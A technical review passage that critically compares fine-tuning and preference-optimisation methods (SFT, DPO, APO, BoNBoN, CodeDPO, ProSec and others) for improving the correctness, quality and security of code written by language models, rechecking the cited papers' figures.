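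Yin and colleagues don't report Pass@5 for the models they trained on quality pairs, but their other scores give a lower bound. Every simple working program is also a working program, so Simple@5 can't be higher than Pass@5. After SFT for complexity, Simple@5 was higher than the original model's Pass@5 for all six models. The trained models must have solved more problems, even though the researchers had selected the examples for simplicity. This makes sense if the models learned the skills of better programmers through SFT. It also means that SFT's lead over DPO may reflect how much a small model can learn by copying good solutions more than a difference between the two methods.

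SFT raised the security rate from 70.2–77.4% to 84.2–90.3%, while DPO alone reached only 71.9–80.9%. Adding DPO after SFT raised the rate for three models and lowered it for three, by less than a percentage point each time. The security benchmark doesn't test whether the code works, so some of the programs it counts as secure may not work.

The sizes of these gains are also odd. SFT improved the rate by 13 to 17 points without ever showing the model a vulnerable program, while DPO, which does use the vulnerable programs, improved it by 0.6 to 3.5. This may be because practice on puzzle solutions made the models write plainer code, which gives a checker less to flag. Running the programs would help settle this.

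The models may still have learned something specific from the contrast between secure and insecure code. On prompts about weak hash functions, the flaw in the password program, five of the six models did better with SFT and DPO than with SFT alone, by 8 to 13 programs out of 275. The other common weaknesses show no such consistent pattern, and Yin and colleagues don't consider the overall differences significant.

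### How DPO can make the preferred answer less likely

Training with DPO on pairs of clean and smelly programs can make a model write more smelly ones, partly because the DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two answers.

Yin and colleagues illustrate this with a model that can give just three answers, with probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. The training data is one pair, with the first answer preferred and the second rejected. Perfect SFT would change the probabilities to 1, 0 and 0. But the DPO loss also goes to zero if they become 0.2, 0.0 and 0.8. The preferred answer is then less likely than before training, and most of the probability is on an answer that isn't in the data.

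It's easier to see why just before the loss reaches zero. With $\beta=1$, probabilities of 0.2 for the preferred answer, 0.001 for the rejected one and 0.799 for all others give a loss of about 0.0075. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.003 and 0.397 give the same loss, because the preferred answer is still 200 times as likely as the rejected one. The loss therefore doesn't favour the second outcome, even though the preferred answer is three times as likely there.

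In this example, whether DPO harms correctness depends on whether the unrated program works. Suppose the preferred program works and the rejected one doesn't. If the unrated program also works, the model's pass rate rises from 80% to 100%. If the unrated program fails, the pass rate falls from 30% to 20%.

The example shows that the loss allows this outcome, but not that training would lead to it. If the model had a separate adjustable score for each answer, a DPO update would raise the preferred answer's score, lower the rejected answer's score by the same amount and leave the unrated answer's score unchanged. The preferred answer would then become more likely relative to both of the others, and the probabilities might become 0.59, 0.05 and 0.36. So the fall must come from how real networks produce text.

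Ren and Sutherland (2024) offer such an explanation, the "squeezing effect", in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. At each position, a language model scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If training lowers one token's probability, the others gain what it loses, but not equally.

If four possible next tokens have probabilities 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and training pushes down the last one, the gradient raises the scores of the other three in proportion to their current probabilities. After one update with a step size of 1, the probabilities are about 0.80, 0.14, 0.06 and 0.002. The last token lost less than 0.01, so nearly all of the most likely token's 0.10 gain came from the two tokens in between, one of which could have been the start of a good program.

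Ren and Sutherland prove for a simple classifier that an update lowering the probability of a rejected option always raises the probability of the most likely remaining option. This squeezing effect is generally worse if the rejected option was already unlikely or the model was already confident.

DPO also pushes up the probability of the preferred answer, which can cancel the effect, but only where both pushes act on the same prediction. Two programs share their context up to the first token where they differ. After that, the model predicts their tokens from different preceding text, so nothing directly opposes the downward push on the rejected program. That push also affects similar programs, including the preferred one, through the shared parameters. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the effect on long answers is more complicated than their proof describes.

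Their measurements fit the theory. They trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on chat data and tracked the probabilities of many kinds of answer. During DPO, the preferred answers, the rejected answers and rephrasings of both became less likely, while the average log-probability of the model's own token-by-token top choices rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. Yin and colleagues repeated the experiment with preference pairs for code correctness and efficiency and found the same pattern, even when they ran SFT first.

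The source of the preference pairs therefore matters. Yin and colleagues trained small models on programs written by people and by much larger models, and a small model would have been unlikely to write many of those programs itself. Ren and Sutherland expect the most squeezing under these conditions.

They propose running SFT on both the preferred and the rejected answers before starting DPO, so that the rejected answer is no longer improbable when DPO lowers its probability. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred the resulting model's answers to those of an ordinary DPO model 69% of the time, and Claude did so 60% of the time. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) proposes weakening the push on a rejected answer once its probability is extremely low. It also warns that a growing gap between the preferred and rejected answers doesn't show where the rest of the probability has gone.

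### Does the best method depend on the goal?

Yin and colleagues propose choosing a method based on whether one can verify that an answer is optimal. When this is possible, because the answer passes every test or has no smells or vulnerabilities, they argue that SFT is enough and that DPO may only make good answers less likely. Efficiency, complexity and conciseness are more open-ended, since there may be a better program than the preferred one. For these, they recommend SFT to bring the model up to the standard of the examples, then DPO to let it find better programs. They conclude that their experiments support both parts of this rule.

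For correctness and smells, the results do support it, while for security the two approaches tie. For the open-ended goals, the answer depends on whether one counts all problems or only working programs. These are the numbers of models, out of six, for which each approach came out ahead:

| Goal | Problems with a program that works and meets the criterion | Share of working programs that meet the criterion |
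|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | SFT then DPO 4, SFT 2 | SFT then DPO 5, SFT 1 |
| Complexity | SFT then DPO 1, SFT 5 | SFT then DPO 3, SFT 2, one tie |
| Conciseness | SFT then DPO 4, SFT 2 | SFT then DPO 6, SFT 0 |

The rule looks right by the share of working programs, with 14 wins to 3. But each approach wins nine times by the number of problems for which the model produced what the user wanted.

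Some of these wins are also small. On Efficient@5, the four models that did better with the added DPO each gained only one or two problems out of 500, while Magicoder lost 13. Across all six models, SFT alone solved eight more problems efficiently than SFT followed by DPO. The study reports one result for each model and method, so we can't tell how much these numbers would change if the training were repeated.

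In one comparison, Yin and colleagues used only the problems that all four versions of a model had solved, so every version was judged on the same tasks. For each problem, they picked one working program at random from each version and recorded which was best. The version trained with SFT and then DPO produced the best program most often. This is better evidence that DPO improves the quality of working programs, but it leaves out every problem that a model could no longer solve after DPO.

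The distinction between verifiable and open-ended goals may also fail to explain when DPO helps. In the three-answer example, DPO helped if the unrated program worked and hurt if it didn't. Similarly, its effect on speed depends on whether the unrated program is faster or slower than the preferred one. Yin and colleagues describe the shift towards such programs as exploration, but the training data are fixed, so the model doesn't try out new programs during DPO. Instead, probability moves towards programs the model was already likely to write. A model that already tends to write good programs could therefore benefit on either kind of goal.

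### Cleaner programs, fewer solved problems

Yin and colleagues also designed a method that removes the need to choose, adaptive preference optimisation (APO). It mixes the two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO}} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

The weight $\alpha$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to an answer's tokens. If this mean is 0.3, the loss is 30% DPO and 70% SFT. As training makes the preferred answers more likely, $\alpha$ rises and DPO makes up more of the loss.

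Replacing SFT with APO for code smells gives the study's clearest example of correctness and quality changing in opposite directions. For Qwen 7B, the share of working programs without smells rose from 94.8% to 96.4%. But Clean@5, the share of problems for which the model produced a clean, working program, fell from 23.6% to 20.0% (from 118 to 100 of the 500 problems), most likely because the model solved fewer problems overall.

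Clean@5 was lower with APO than with SFT for all six models, including Qwen 7B, but the share of clean programs was higher with APO for five of them. When the researchers trained for correctness, APO tied with SFT on two models and did worse on the other four. They describe the two methods as broadly comparable on these goals, which is more favorable to APO than the results support.

APO does better on conciseness, beating both SFT alone and SFT followed by DPO on Concise@5 for five of the six models. For complexity, the researchers compared APO only with SFT followed by DPO, and APO won on Simple@5 for four models. But SFT alone was the stronger of the two earlier methods on complexity, and APO beats SFT alone for only one model.

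A different problem is that three of the six efficiency scores reported for APO aren't possible with five programs for each of 500 problems, because Efficient@5 would then have to be a multiple of 0.2%. One of the three is the 21.9% for Magicoder, which the paper cites as an example of APO's advantage. These scores may be misprints or come from a different set of problems, but they aren't good evidence until someone explains them.

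### When models write their own pairs

*Code-Optimise* (Gee, Gritta and colleagues, 2024) found nearly the opposite, with DPO clearly ahead of SFT. Four open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters each wrote 100 solutions to each of 384 MBPP problems, and each model was then trained on its own solutions. Before training, the researchers tested every solution and timed it repeatedly. For DPO, they used pairs of passing and failing programs, pairs of quick and slow programs, or both. For SFT, they used either all the passing programs or only the fastest quarter.

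On average, the DPO models had higher pass@1, pass@10 and pass@100 than the original and SFT models, on both MBPP and HumanEval. SFT improved pass@1 slightly but did not improve pass@10 or pass@100.

In this study, training only on the pairs of passing and failing programs gave the best overall correctness on HumanEval, but the resulting code tended to be somewhat slower. Training on the pairs of quick and slow programs reduced running time by up to 6% on MBPP and 3% on HumanEval, and also helped the models solve more problems. Training on both kinds of pair improved correctness and speed, but wasn't the best for either.

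The speed comparison covered only problems that every version of a model could solve, so a model couldn't look faster just by failing the hard ones. However, this left only 30% of HumanEval for the smallest model. Some of the speedup came from removing unnecessary code. The original models often added test calls or example output after the function, and DPO taught them to write only the code they needed. SFT made programs longer, probably because it reinforced the models' own tendency to write too much.

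The source of the training programs could explain why the two studies disagree. A model has little to learn from SFT on programs it can already write, and DPO should cause little squeezing because the model already gives those programs a fairly high probability. In the study by Yin and colleagues, the programs came from stronger programmers, so the model had more to learn from SFT and DPO could do more damage. But the studies also differ in their models, problems and numbers of samples, and neither isolates the effect of the pairs' source.

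*Focused-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) had each of five models generate its own programs and tests, then used that data to compare SFT with standard DPO. On HumanEval+, SFT did at least as well as DPO for all five models. On LiveCodeBench, a set of harder contest problems, SFT did better for three models and DPO for two. In these tests, training models on their own programs wasn't enough to make DPO the better method.

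Focused-DPO is based on the idea that a few tokens often decide whether a program works. The researchers took pairs of working and failing programs that differed only in the middle, and had a model complete each program from the end of that middle part. 90% of the completed programs passed with the correct middle, and 3% with the incorrect one. Focused-DPO therefore gives the middle part twice the normal weight and doesn't penalize the rejected program's ending, which is often fine.

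This raised Qwen 7B's HumanEval+ score from 84.1% to 87.8%, while standard DPO raised it to 85.4%. The model's developers had already given it extensive SFT and DPO. When training also pushed down the rejected ending, the score was only 86.6%, which is consistent with standard DPO also suppressing useful code. Putting five times the normal weight on the middle part lowered the score to 76.8%, well below the original 84.1%. Zhang and colleagues measured only correctness and left efficiency, readability and security to future work. The method might suit security well, since the choice between MD5 and scrypt also comes down to a few tokens.

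An earlier method from the same group aimed to improve both correctness and efficiency. In *CodeDPO*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) used a larger model to write programs and tests, and built 93,000 pairs for correctness and 21,000 for efficiency. They trained on both sets together and added an SFT loss on the preferred answers to the DPO loss, much as APO does. SFT on another dataset had already raised the HumanEval score of a 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder model from 47.6% to 73.2%, and CodeDPO raised it to 83.5%. Across the models they tested, programs ran 1.25 to 1.45 times as fast after CodeDPO training, measured on problems that a model had solved both before and after it.

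In an experiment with a smaller model, most of the benefit came from training on the preferred programs alone. The original model solved 31.5% of HumanEval. SFT on the preferred programs raised this to 39.0%, and CodeDPO reached 42.1%, a further five problems out of 164. The quality of the labels mattered more than the choice of method. When the researchers picked the preferred and rejected programs at random, the score fell to 21.3%, well below that of the original model.

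Zhang and colleagues also compare CodeDPO with PLUM, which uses tests written by GPT-4 to sort good programs from bad ones. PLUM trains on individual programs labeled good or bad instead of balanced pairs, and doesn't consider efficiency. CodeDPO scored higher in most comparisons, but PLUM scored higher on HumanEval+ for StarCoder2 7B, with 39.6% against 34.2%. The PLUM figures come from its own paper, so differences in setup could account for some of the gaps.

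All these methods rely on programs collected before training, which may limit how much they can improve efficiency. *Afterburner* compares SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, and reports that the gains from SFT and DPO soon level off. Reinforcement learning with feedback from running the code kept improving, raising pass@1 from 47% to 62% and the chance of beating human submissions on efficiency from 31% to 45%. Feng, Xu and colleagues, in *Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation*, also identify fixed training data as a bottleneck, and use reinforcement learning so the model can discover faster programs during training.

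## Are quality attributes easier to improve than correctness?

Yin and colleagues found that training changed complexity a great deal and efficiency much less, so some quality attributes are easier to improve than others. *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM* (Sivapiran and Uddin, 2026) reports that preference training improves the quality of generated code more, and more reliably, than its correctness, and advises developers to train for quality first. But its main figure for quality appears to average only the scores that improved, and the advantage disappears when all the scores are counted.

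### The experiment

Sivapiran and Uddin trained five small open models from 2023 and 2024: Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, CodeLlama 7B, and DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B and 7B. They used two versions of each, the base model and an instruction-tuned model, which its developers had already fine-tuned to follow requests. They trained all ten with SFT and then with either DPO or a method called BoNBoN.

Each model wrote its own training data. Starting from functions in a public collection of source code, it listed the programming concepts involved, wrote a task based on them and answered the task several times. The researchers ran the answers, then picked a passing one at random as preferred and a failing one as rejected. They did this twice for each of the five models, once with prompts about correctness and once with prompts about quality. Each round produced 31,000 to 73,000 pairs.

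Four benchmarks cover the functional side: HumanEval+, MBPP+, EvoEval (828 problems altered from existing ones to make memorised solutions less useful) and EvalPerf (118 tasks that test whether solutions are as efficient as a reference). One benchmark, CODAL, covers the quality side. Its 500 problems are divided equally among five dimensions: instruction following, explanation, complexity and efficiency, readability, and style. A language model rates each answer out of ten.

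This division is a bit odd because EvalPerf measures efficiency, which is a quality attribute, while CODAL's explanation score mostly measures the text that comes with a program.

### How BoNBoN works

BoNBoN comes from Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*. In best-of-$n$ sampling, a model writes $n$ answers, a reward function ranks them, and the user gets the best one. With $n=8$, this answer beats a ninth, ordinary answer 8 times out of 9, because the ninth has only a one in nine chance of being the best of them all. Gui and colleagues prove that this is within a percentage point of the highest win rate that any method could reach while staying equally close to the original model. The drawback is that every request costs $n$ answers, so they train the model to produce the best-of-$n$ answer directly:

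$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BoNBoN}} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} - c_n\right)^2\right]$$

$y_w$ and $y_l$ are the best and worst of the $n$ answers, $\alpha$ is a fixed weight, and the SFT loss applies to the best answer. Unlike the DPO loss, the squared term sets a target for the gap between the two answers, $c_n = (n-1)\sum_{k=1}^{n-1} 1/k$. This target is the average amount by which best-of-$n$ sampling widens the gap, and it grows from 1 for $n=2$ to about 18 for $n=8$. Like the DPO loss, the squared term still allows both answers to become less likely, which the SFT term is meant to prevent.

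Gui and colleagues tested BoNBoN on dialogue and summarisation, but not on code, with a model of 2.8 billion parameters. BoNBoN changed the length of the answers little, while DPO models with similar win rates nearly doubled it.

Sivapiran and Uddin's version differs in a way that could matter. They use a random passing answer and a random failing one, so all the passing answers tie, while the formula for $c_n$ assumes that no two answers do. If a fraction $p$ of a model's answers pass, choosing a passing one out of $n$ whenever there is one widens the gap by

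$$\log\frac{1-(1-p)^n}{p} - (n-1)\log(1-p)$$

For $p=0.4$ and $n=8$, this is about 4.5. A target of 18 would push the model much further than would the sampling it's supposed to imitate. Sivapiran and Uddin don't give their values of $n$ or $c_n$, so it's hard to tell how much this affected their results.

### Where the averages come from

For the instruction-tuned models, Sivapiran and Uddin report that training improved functional performance in 51% of cases and quality in 53%. They put the average improvement at 4.9% for functional performance and 10.6% for quality. These are the average CODAL scores:

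| Instruction-tuned model | Before | SFT | SFT, then DPO | SFT, then BoNBoN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 5.42 | 5.15 | 6.53 | 6.46 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 7.59 | 7.58 | 7.58 | 7.48 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B | 6.19 | 6.26 | 6.20 | 6.22 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.32 | 3.33 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.37 |

These results don't seem to show a 10.6% improvement. With DPO or BoNBoN, only Llama gains more than 1%, and CodeLlama loses over a quarter of its score. The mean relative change across the five models is about −1% with DPO and −4% with BoNBoN.

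Sivapiran and Uddin don't explain how they calculated the 10.6%, but one calculation reproduces it. Each model has six CODAL scores, one for each dimension and one for the average, 30 in total. For each score, the calculation compares the original model with the best of the three trained versions. The trained version scores higher in 16 cases, or 53%, and the mean gain in those 16 cases is 10.6%. Both percentages match the paper's, so Sivapiran and Uddin probably used this method.

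The 10.6% therefore leaves out the 14 scores that fell or stayed the same. The mean change over all 30 scores is −0.4%, even with the best of three methods chosen each time, which a developer can't do without training and testing all three. Llama accounts for six of the 16 improved scores, and the other ten rose by 3.3% on average.

The same calculation for the functional scores doesn't quite reproduce the published numbers. Each of the five models has 12 functional scores, and 29 of the 60 improve, by an average of 6.2% rather than the published 4.9%. Sivapiran and Uddin may have included more categories, since they mention two EvoEval scores that aren't in their tables. The mean change over all 60 scores is +0.6%, slightly better than the −0.4% for quality. Both are close to zero, so the published scores are not evidence that quality was easier to improve.

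Quality wasn't more predictable than correctness either. In Sivapiran's master's thesis, *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2026), the change in the average CODAL score with DPO ranged from −27% to +20%, while the change on HumanEval+ ranged only from −8% to +3%. Sivapiran nevertheless describes the improvements in quality as consistent and functional training as unreliable.

A low starting score can distort these percentages. CodeLlama lost only 0.16 points with DPO, but this outweighs Llama's gain of 1.11 points in the relative average. Without CodeLlama, the average change for DPO rises from −1% to +5%. In points, the five models gained 0.18 on average, but only because of Llama, as the other four lost 0.05 on average.

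A more basic problem with comparing 10.6% to 4.9% is that the two percentages don't measure the same thing. Unlike a rating scale, a pass rate has a natural zero, where nothing works. If the judge's scale ran from 0 to 9 instead of 1 to 10, Llama's improvement would be 25% instead of 20%, with no change in the code. Pass rates also have a ceiling. Qwen already solved 85% of HumanEval, so its pass rate couldn't have risen by more than 17%.

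Llama's quality and correctness do seem to have moved in opposite directions. With DPO, its CODAL score rose by 20%, but the number of HumanEval+ problems it solved fell from 90 to 83 out of 164. However, Sivapiran and Uddin built separate training sets for the two goals, and their tables don't show which one produced each score. If they tested each model only on the goal it was trained for, the higher quality and the lower correctness come from two different models. They also don't report how many programs were both correct and well written.

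Llama's results also contradict one of the study's recommendations. Sivapiran and Uddin advise developers to consider stopping early if a model gets worse during SFT, because such models rarely recover. Llama's readability score fell from 6.03 to 4.52 during SFT, then rose to 6.45 with DPO. A developer who stopped early would have missed the largest quality improvement in the study.

### Does it matter where training starts?

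Base models improved much more than instruction-tuned models in relative terms. Sivapiran and Uddin report an average functional gain of 28.8% for base models, almost six times the figure for instruction-tuned models. Their most striking quality result is a 75% gain for the CodeLlama base model, from 0.48 to 0.84 on CODAL's ten-point scale.

| Model | Base, before | Base, SFT then BoNBoN | Instruction-tuned, no further training |
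|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.03 | 0.03 | 5.42 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 1.27 | 1.47 | 7.59 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B | 1.15 | 1.47 | 6.19 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 0.19 | 0.24 | 3.35 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.60 |

Except for CodeLlama, the trained base models remain far below the publicly available instruction-tuned models. Percentages calculated from small counts exaggerate losses too. Sivapiran and Uddin describe a 40% drop in the CodeLlama base model's HumanEval score, from five solved problems to three, as a catastrophic failure and contrast it with the reliable gains in quality.

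Llama's functional gains are larger. DPO raised the number of HumanEval problems the base model solved from 61 to 87, though the instruction-tuned version solved 100 without further training. On MBPP+, the base model scored 57.4% after BoNBoN, higher than the instruction-tuned version's 54.2%. This result is an exception to Sivapiran and Uddin's conclusion that base models remain inferior after training.

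One of Llama's other reported gains may be an error. The paper reports that BoNBoN raised the base model's score on EvoEval's difficult problems from 17% to 33%, a relative improvement of 94%. But after BoNBoN, the base and instruction-tuned versions have identical scores in five of the seven EvoEval categories, including this one. The two versions score differently almost everywhere else, so somebody may have copied the numbers from one column to the other.

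Sivapiran and Uddin explain the difference between starting points with the stability–plasticity dilemma, an idea from neuroscience and research on sequential learning. A plastic network learns new tasks quickly but can lose old abilities (catastrophic forgetting), while a stable network keeps its abilities but learns new ones less easily. In their view, base models are plastic and instruction-tuned models are stable, so base models have more to gain from preference training. Qwen fits this pattern, since its base version gained 0.15 points on CODAL with DPO while its instruction-tuned version lost 0.01.

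Other results don't fit the idea that instruction-tuned models are hard to change and better at keeping their abilities. The largest change in points was a gain of 1.11 for Llama, an instruction-tuned model. Sivapiran and Uddin also count more catastrophic failures among the instruction-tuned models (20%) than among the base models (none).

A simpler explanation is that base models have never learned to answer requests, and almost any SFT on tasks and answers teaches them to do so. CodeLlama's scores are consistent with this. SFT alone raised its base version from 0.48 to 0.77, most of the 75% gain, and BoNBoN added only 0.07. Instruction-tuned models have already learned to answer requests, so they have less to gain from more SFT. Testing this explanation would require checking how many of the base models' answers were attempts at the task.

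For a developer choosing a model to deploy, the final score matters more than how much it has improved. Sivapiran and Uddin partly disagree. They surveyed 30 practitioners, recruited through personal contacts and referrals, and 47% preferred a hypothetical model that had improved by 40% to reach a score of 80% over one that had improved by 5% to reach 85%. But the survey described the first model's gains as better security, compliance and readability, and the second model's code as having standard quality, so respondents who chose the first may simply have wanted secure code.

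### What the quality pairs contain

It's unclear how much a model could learn about quality from the quality pairs. Sivapiran and Uddin built them by changing the prompts to focus on each of the five dimensions, but the only labelling rule they describe is the one they used for correctness, under which a passing answer is preferred to a failing one. A readability pair might therefore consist of two equally readable programs, only one of which works. Such a pair would contain no information about readability.

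SFT could still have taught the models something about quality if the prompts led them to write better code than usual. Sivapiran and Uddin argue that the results support their approach, because the base models specialised for code improved across the five dimensions and the dimensions responded differently. But a base model that learns to answer requests would probably improve on every dimension too, whatever the labels meant. A better test would compare these pairs with pairs in which both programs pass and a separate measure picks the more readable one, as Yin and colleagues did for code smells and complexity.

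### The benchmark and its judge

CODAL comes from *CodeUltraFeedback*, an earlier attempt by Weyssow, Kamanda and colleagues (2024) to train for quality. They collected 10,000 programming requests, 2,000 for each of the five dimensions. For each request, four models chosen at random from a pool of 14 wrote answers, which GPT-3.5 rated from 1 to 5. They set aside 500 requests as a benchmark and used the rest for DPO, with the highest-rated answer to each request preferred to the lowest-rated one. These pairs do reflect quality, or at least GPT-3.5's opinion of it.

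They trained the instruction-tuned version of CodeLlama 7B, first with SFT on about 100,000 answers written by GPT-4 and then with DPO. On the benchmark, two judges compared the model's answers with reference answers by GPT-4:

| CodeLlama 7B, instruction-tuned | Quality, GPT-3.5 as judge | Quality, GPT-4 as judge | HumanEval pass@1 | HumanEval+ pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 5.46 | 4.72 | 37.9% | 33.2% |
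| SFT | 5.83 | 5.84 | 51.2% | 45.6% |
| DPO | 6.79 | 5.08 | 42.3% | 35.8% |
| SFT, then DPO | 7.08 | 5.85 | 43.1% | 36.7% |

The judges, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, gave the model almost the same score after SFT. After DPO, the score from GPT-3.5 rose by 1.25 points and the score from GPT-4 by 0.01. GPT-3.5 had also rated the training answers, so DPO may mostly have taught the model to write what GPT-3.5 rates highly.

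Adding DPO to SFT clearly reduced correctness, lowering the HumanEval score by 8 points, more than half of what SFT had gained. Weyssow and colleagues call this a slight reduction and emphasise that the final model still solves more problems than the original. They think the score fell because DPO favoured answers for their quality rather than for whether they worked. Preference training either improved quality while lowering correctness or only lowered correctness, depending on which judge is right.

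Weyssow and colleagues have some evidence supporting GPT-3.5's ratings. Two of the researchers rated 100 of the final model's answers, and their ratings agreed more closely with GPT-3.5's than with GPT-4's, especially on readability. But they rated only the final model, so this doesn't show whether people would have noticed an improvement over SFT. On HumanEval+ solutions, GPT-4 rated programs that passed the tests clearly higher than programs that failed, while GPT-3.5 rated the two groups almost the same, even though it was instructed to assess correctness.

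Sivapiran and Uddin also chose GPT-3.5 as their judge, after comparing three models with a human annotator on 200 problems. GPT-3.5 agreed best with the annotator. Its weighted kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) was 0.64 when ratings up to three points apart counted as agreement, and 0.38 when they had to be within one point. Averaging over hundreds of problems cancels out random errors but not a systematic bias toward, say, longer comments. DPO changed the scores of four of the five instruction-tuned models by less than 0.2 points, so even a small bias could determine whether a model seems to improve.

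EvalPerf measures efficiency by running the code, so it provides a rough check on the judge. With DPO, the judge's score for complexity and efficiency rose from 5.21 to 6.85 for the instruction-tuned Llama, but the model's EvalPerf score fell from 57.4% to 56.4%. For CodeLlama, the judge's score fell and the EvalPerf score rose. The two measures moved in the same direction for only two of the five models, both from the DeepSeek family. A higher efficiency rating therefore isn't good evidence that the code runs faster. This doesn't prove that the judge was wrong, because the tasks are different and the scores may come from models trained on different data.

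Some of the CODAL scores are hard to explain. Sivapiran and Uddin's formula uses ratings from 1 to 10, so no average should be below 1, but four of their ten models start below it. Elsewhere they describe the scale as 0 to 10, so answers that the judge couldn't rate may have counted as zero. They report a score of 0.60 for instruction-tuned CodeLlama, while Weyssow and colleagues report 6.00 for the same model, with GPT-3.5 as both the judge and the source of the reference answers. A stricter judge probably doesn't explain the gap, because the two studies' scores for similar DeepSeek models, 6.70 and 6.19, are fairly close. If most of CodeLlama's answers were blank or unreadable, the changes in its score, including the 75% gain, are weak evidence about the quality of its code.

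Neither study tested security. Sivapiran and Uddin introduce aligned code by comparing a function that hashes passwords using a salt and PBKDF2 with one that writes them to a text file, but none of their benchmarks would penalise a model for choosing the text file. The second half of Sivapiran's thesis addresses security, but without any training. It uses optimised prompts and a technique that keeps the model's attention on the security requirements, and reports security improvements of 20–33% when a model gets ten attempts at each task.

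## Does training for security leave the code working?

Several research groups have trained models to write secure code, and most report that the trained models solve at least as many ordinary programming problems as before. But they usually measured security and correctness on different tasks, which can miss programs that are secure but don't work. Researchers who later ran tests and security checks on the same programs found many that passed every security check only because the model had left out the code that does the job. It's less clear how much of this the training caused.

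### Learning from past fixes

The first methods learned from real vulnerabilities that programmers had fixed. In 2023, He and Vechev introduced SVEN, which puts a prefix, a short sequence of learned vectors, in front of the user's prompt. Training produces one prefix that makes secure code more likely, which the developer uses, and another that makes vulnerable code more likely. Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, ran SVEN with CodeGen, an older family of open models. With the secure prefix, 93.7% of programs from the 2.7-billion-parameter version passed CodeQL's security checks, but its HumanEval pass@1 fell from 14.0% to 11.7%. Scores also fell slightly for a smaller and a larger version.

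SafeCoder (He, Vero and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes the model itself on a mix of ordinary instruction examples and 465 examples of vulnerable code paired with its fix. One loss trains the model to reproduce the fixed code, and a second makes the vulnerable code less likely. Xu, Su and colleagues (2025) point out in *PROSEC* that these 465 examples came from a search of 145 million code changes. Such examples are rare partly because programmers avoid most insecure code before they save their work.

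Whether SafeCoder makes generated code less correct depends on which model it is compared with. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) found that SafeCoder raised CodeLlama 7B's HumanEval pass@1 from the base model's 30.4% to 36.5%. But Xu and colleagues compared it with the instruction-tuned version that CodeLlama's developers released. On a version of HumanEval in several programming languages, SafeCoder scored 19.8% and the developers' version scored 24.9%. Xu and colleagues also trained the developers' version further on SafeCoder's security examples, using a preference method, and it scored 27.8%. So the security examples probably didn't cause SafeCoder's lower score. SafeCoder replaces the developers' instruction tuning with its own, which may be weaker.

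SafeCoder's security figures vary even more. Tessa and colleagues give a secure rate of 89.0% for CodeLlama 7B under SafeCoder's own evaluation, which checks only for the weakness that each prompt is meant to provoke. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* counted every issue that CodeQL or Bandit found. On the SecurityEval benchmark, 51.7% of SafeCoder's valid programs had at least one issue, compared with 55.6% for the base model. On LLMSecEval, the share rose from 47.8% for the base model to 69.2% for SafeCoder.

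### ProSec and the cost of overdoing it

Xu and colleagues designed ProSec to get around the shortage of real examples and to work on models that have already finished their other training. Ordinary prompts rarely lead to vulnerable code (about 0.7% of those in a standard instruction set do), so ProSec first creates prompts that will. For a given programming language and type of weakness, a general model lists situations in which the weakness tends to appear, then rewrites ordinary tasks to fit them. For example, one task asks for a Java program that finds the first non-repeating character in a text. The rewritten version asks for a web application that does this and displays the user's text on the page, which could let an attacker insert a malicious script.

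The model being trained then answers the rewritten task several times. When a static analyser flags an answer, the model gets the warning and tries to fix the code, and the analyser checks the new version. The fixed program and the vulnerable one form a preference pair. Because the model wrote both, training on the pair requires smaller changes to how it normally writes.

Training on these pairs alone could teach the model to add security code everywhere. For example, a function that makes text safe for a web page would garble the output of a program that prints to the command line. ProSec therefore adds a second set of pairs to preserve what the researchers call utility. In each of these pairs, the prompt is the ordinary task, the preferred answer is the model's ordinary program, and the rejected answer is the fixed program from the rewritten task.

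To choose the most useful of these pairs, the researchers first train a copy of the model on the security pairs alone and save it every 100 steps. They then keep the pairs containing ordinary programs that become less likely as the fixed programs become more likely, because security training is most likely to suppress those programs.

ProSec usually trains with SimPO, a variant of DPO that doesn't need a reference model:

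$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

Dividing by the lengths $|y_w|$ and $|y_l|$ gives each answer's average log-probability per token, so a long answer isn't at a disadvantage. The constant $\gamma$ sets how much higher the preferred answer should score than the rejected one.

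| Model | Further training | Vulnerable programs | HumanEval, several languages | MBPP, several languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 mini | None | 50.6% | 32.4% | 40.5% |
| | SafeCoder's security examples | 44.7% | 28.9% | 41.8% |
| | ProSec | 33.5% | 34.2% | 44.0% |
| CodeLlama 7B | None | 52.0% | 24.9% | 34.5% |
| | SafeCoder's security examples | 40.3% | 27.8% | 35.3% |
| | ProSec | 26.0% | 29.0% | 39.9% |

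ProSec reduced vulnerable code and slightly improved correctness in both models. It also made three other models more secure, although one of them, Phi-4 mini, scored about a point lower on each correctness benchmark.

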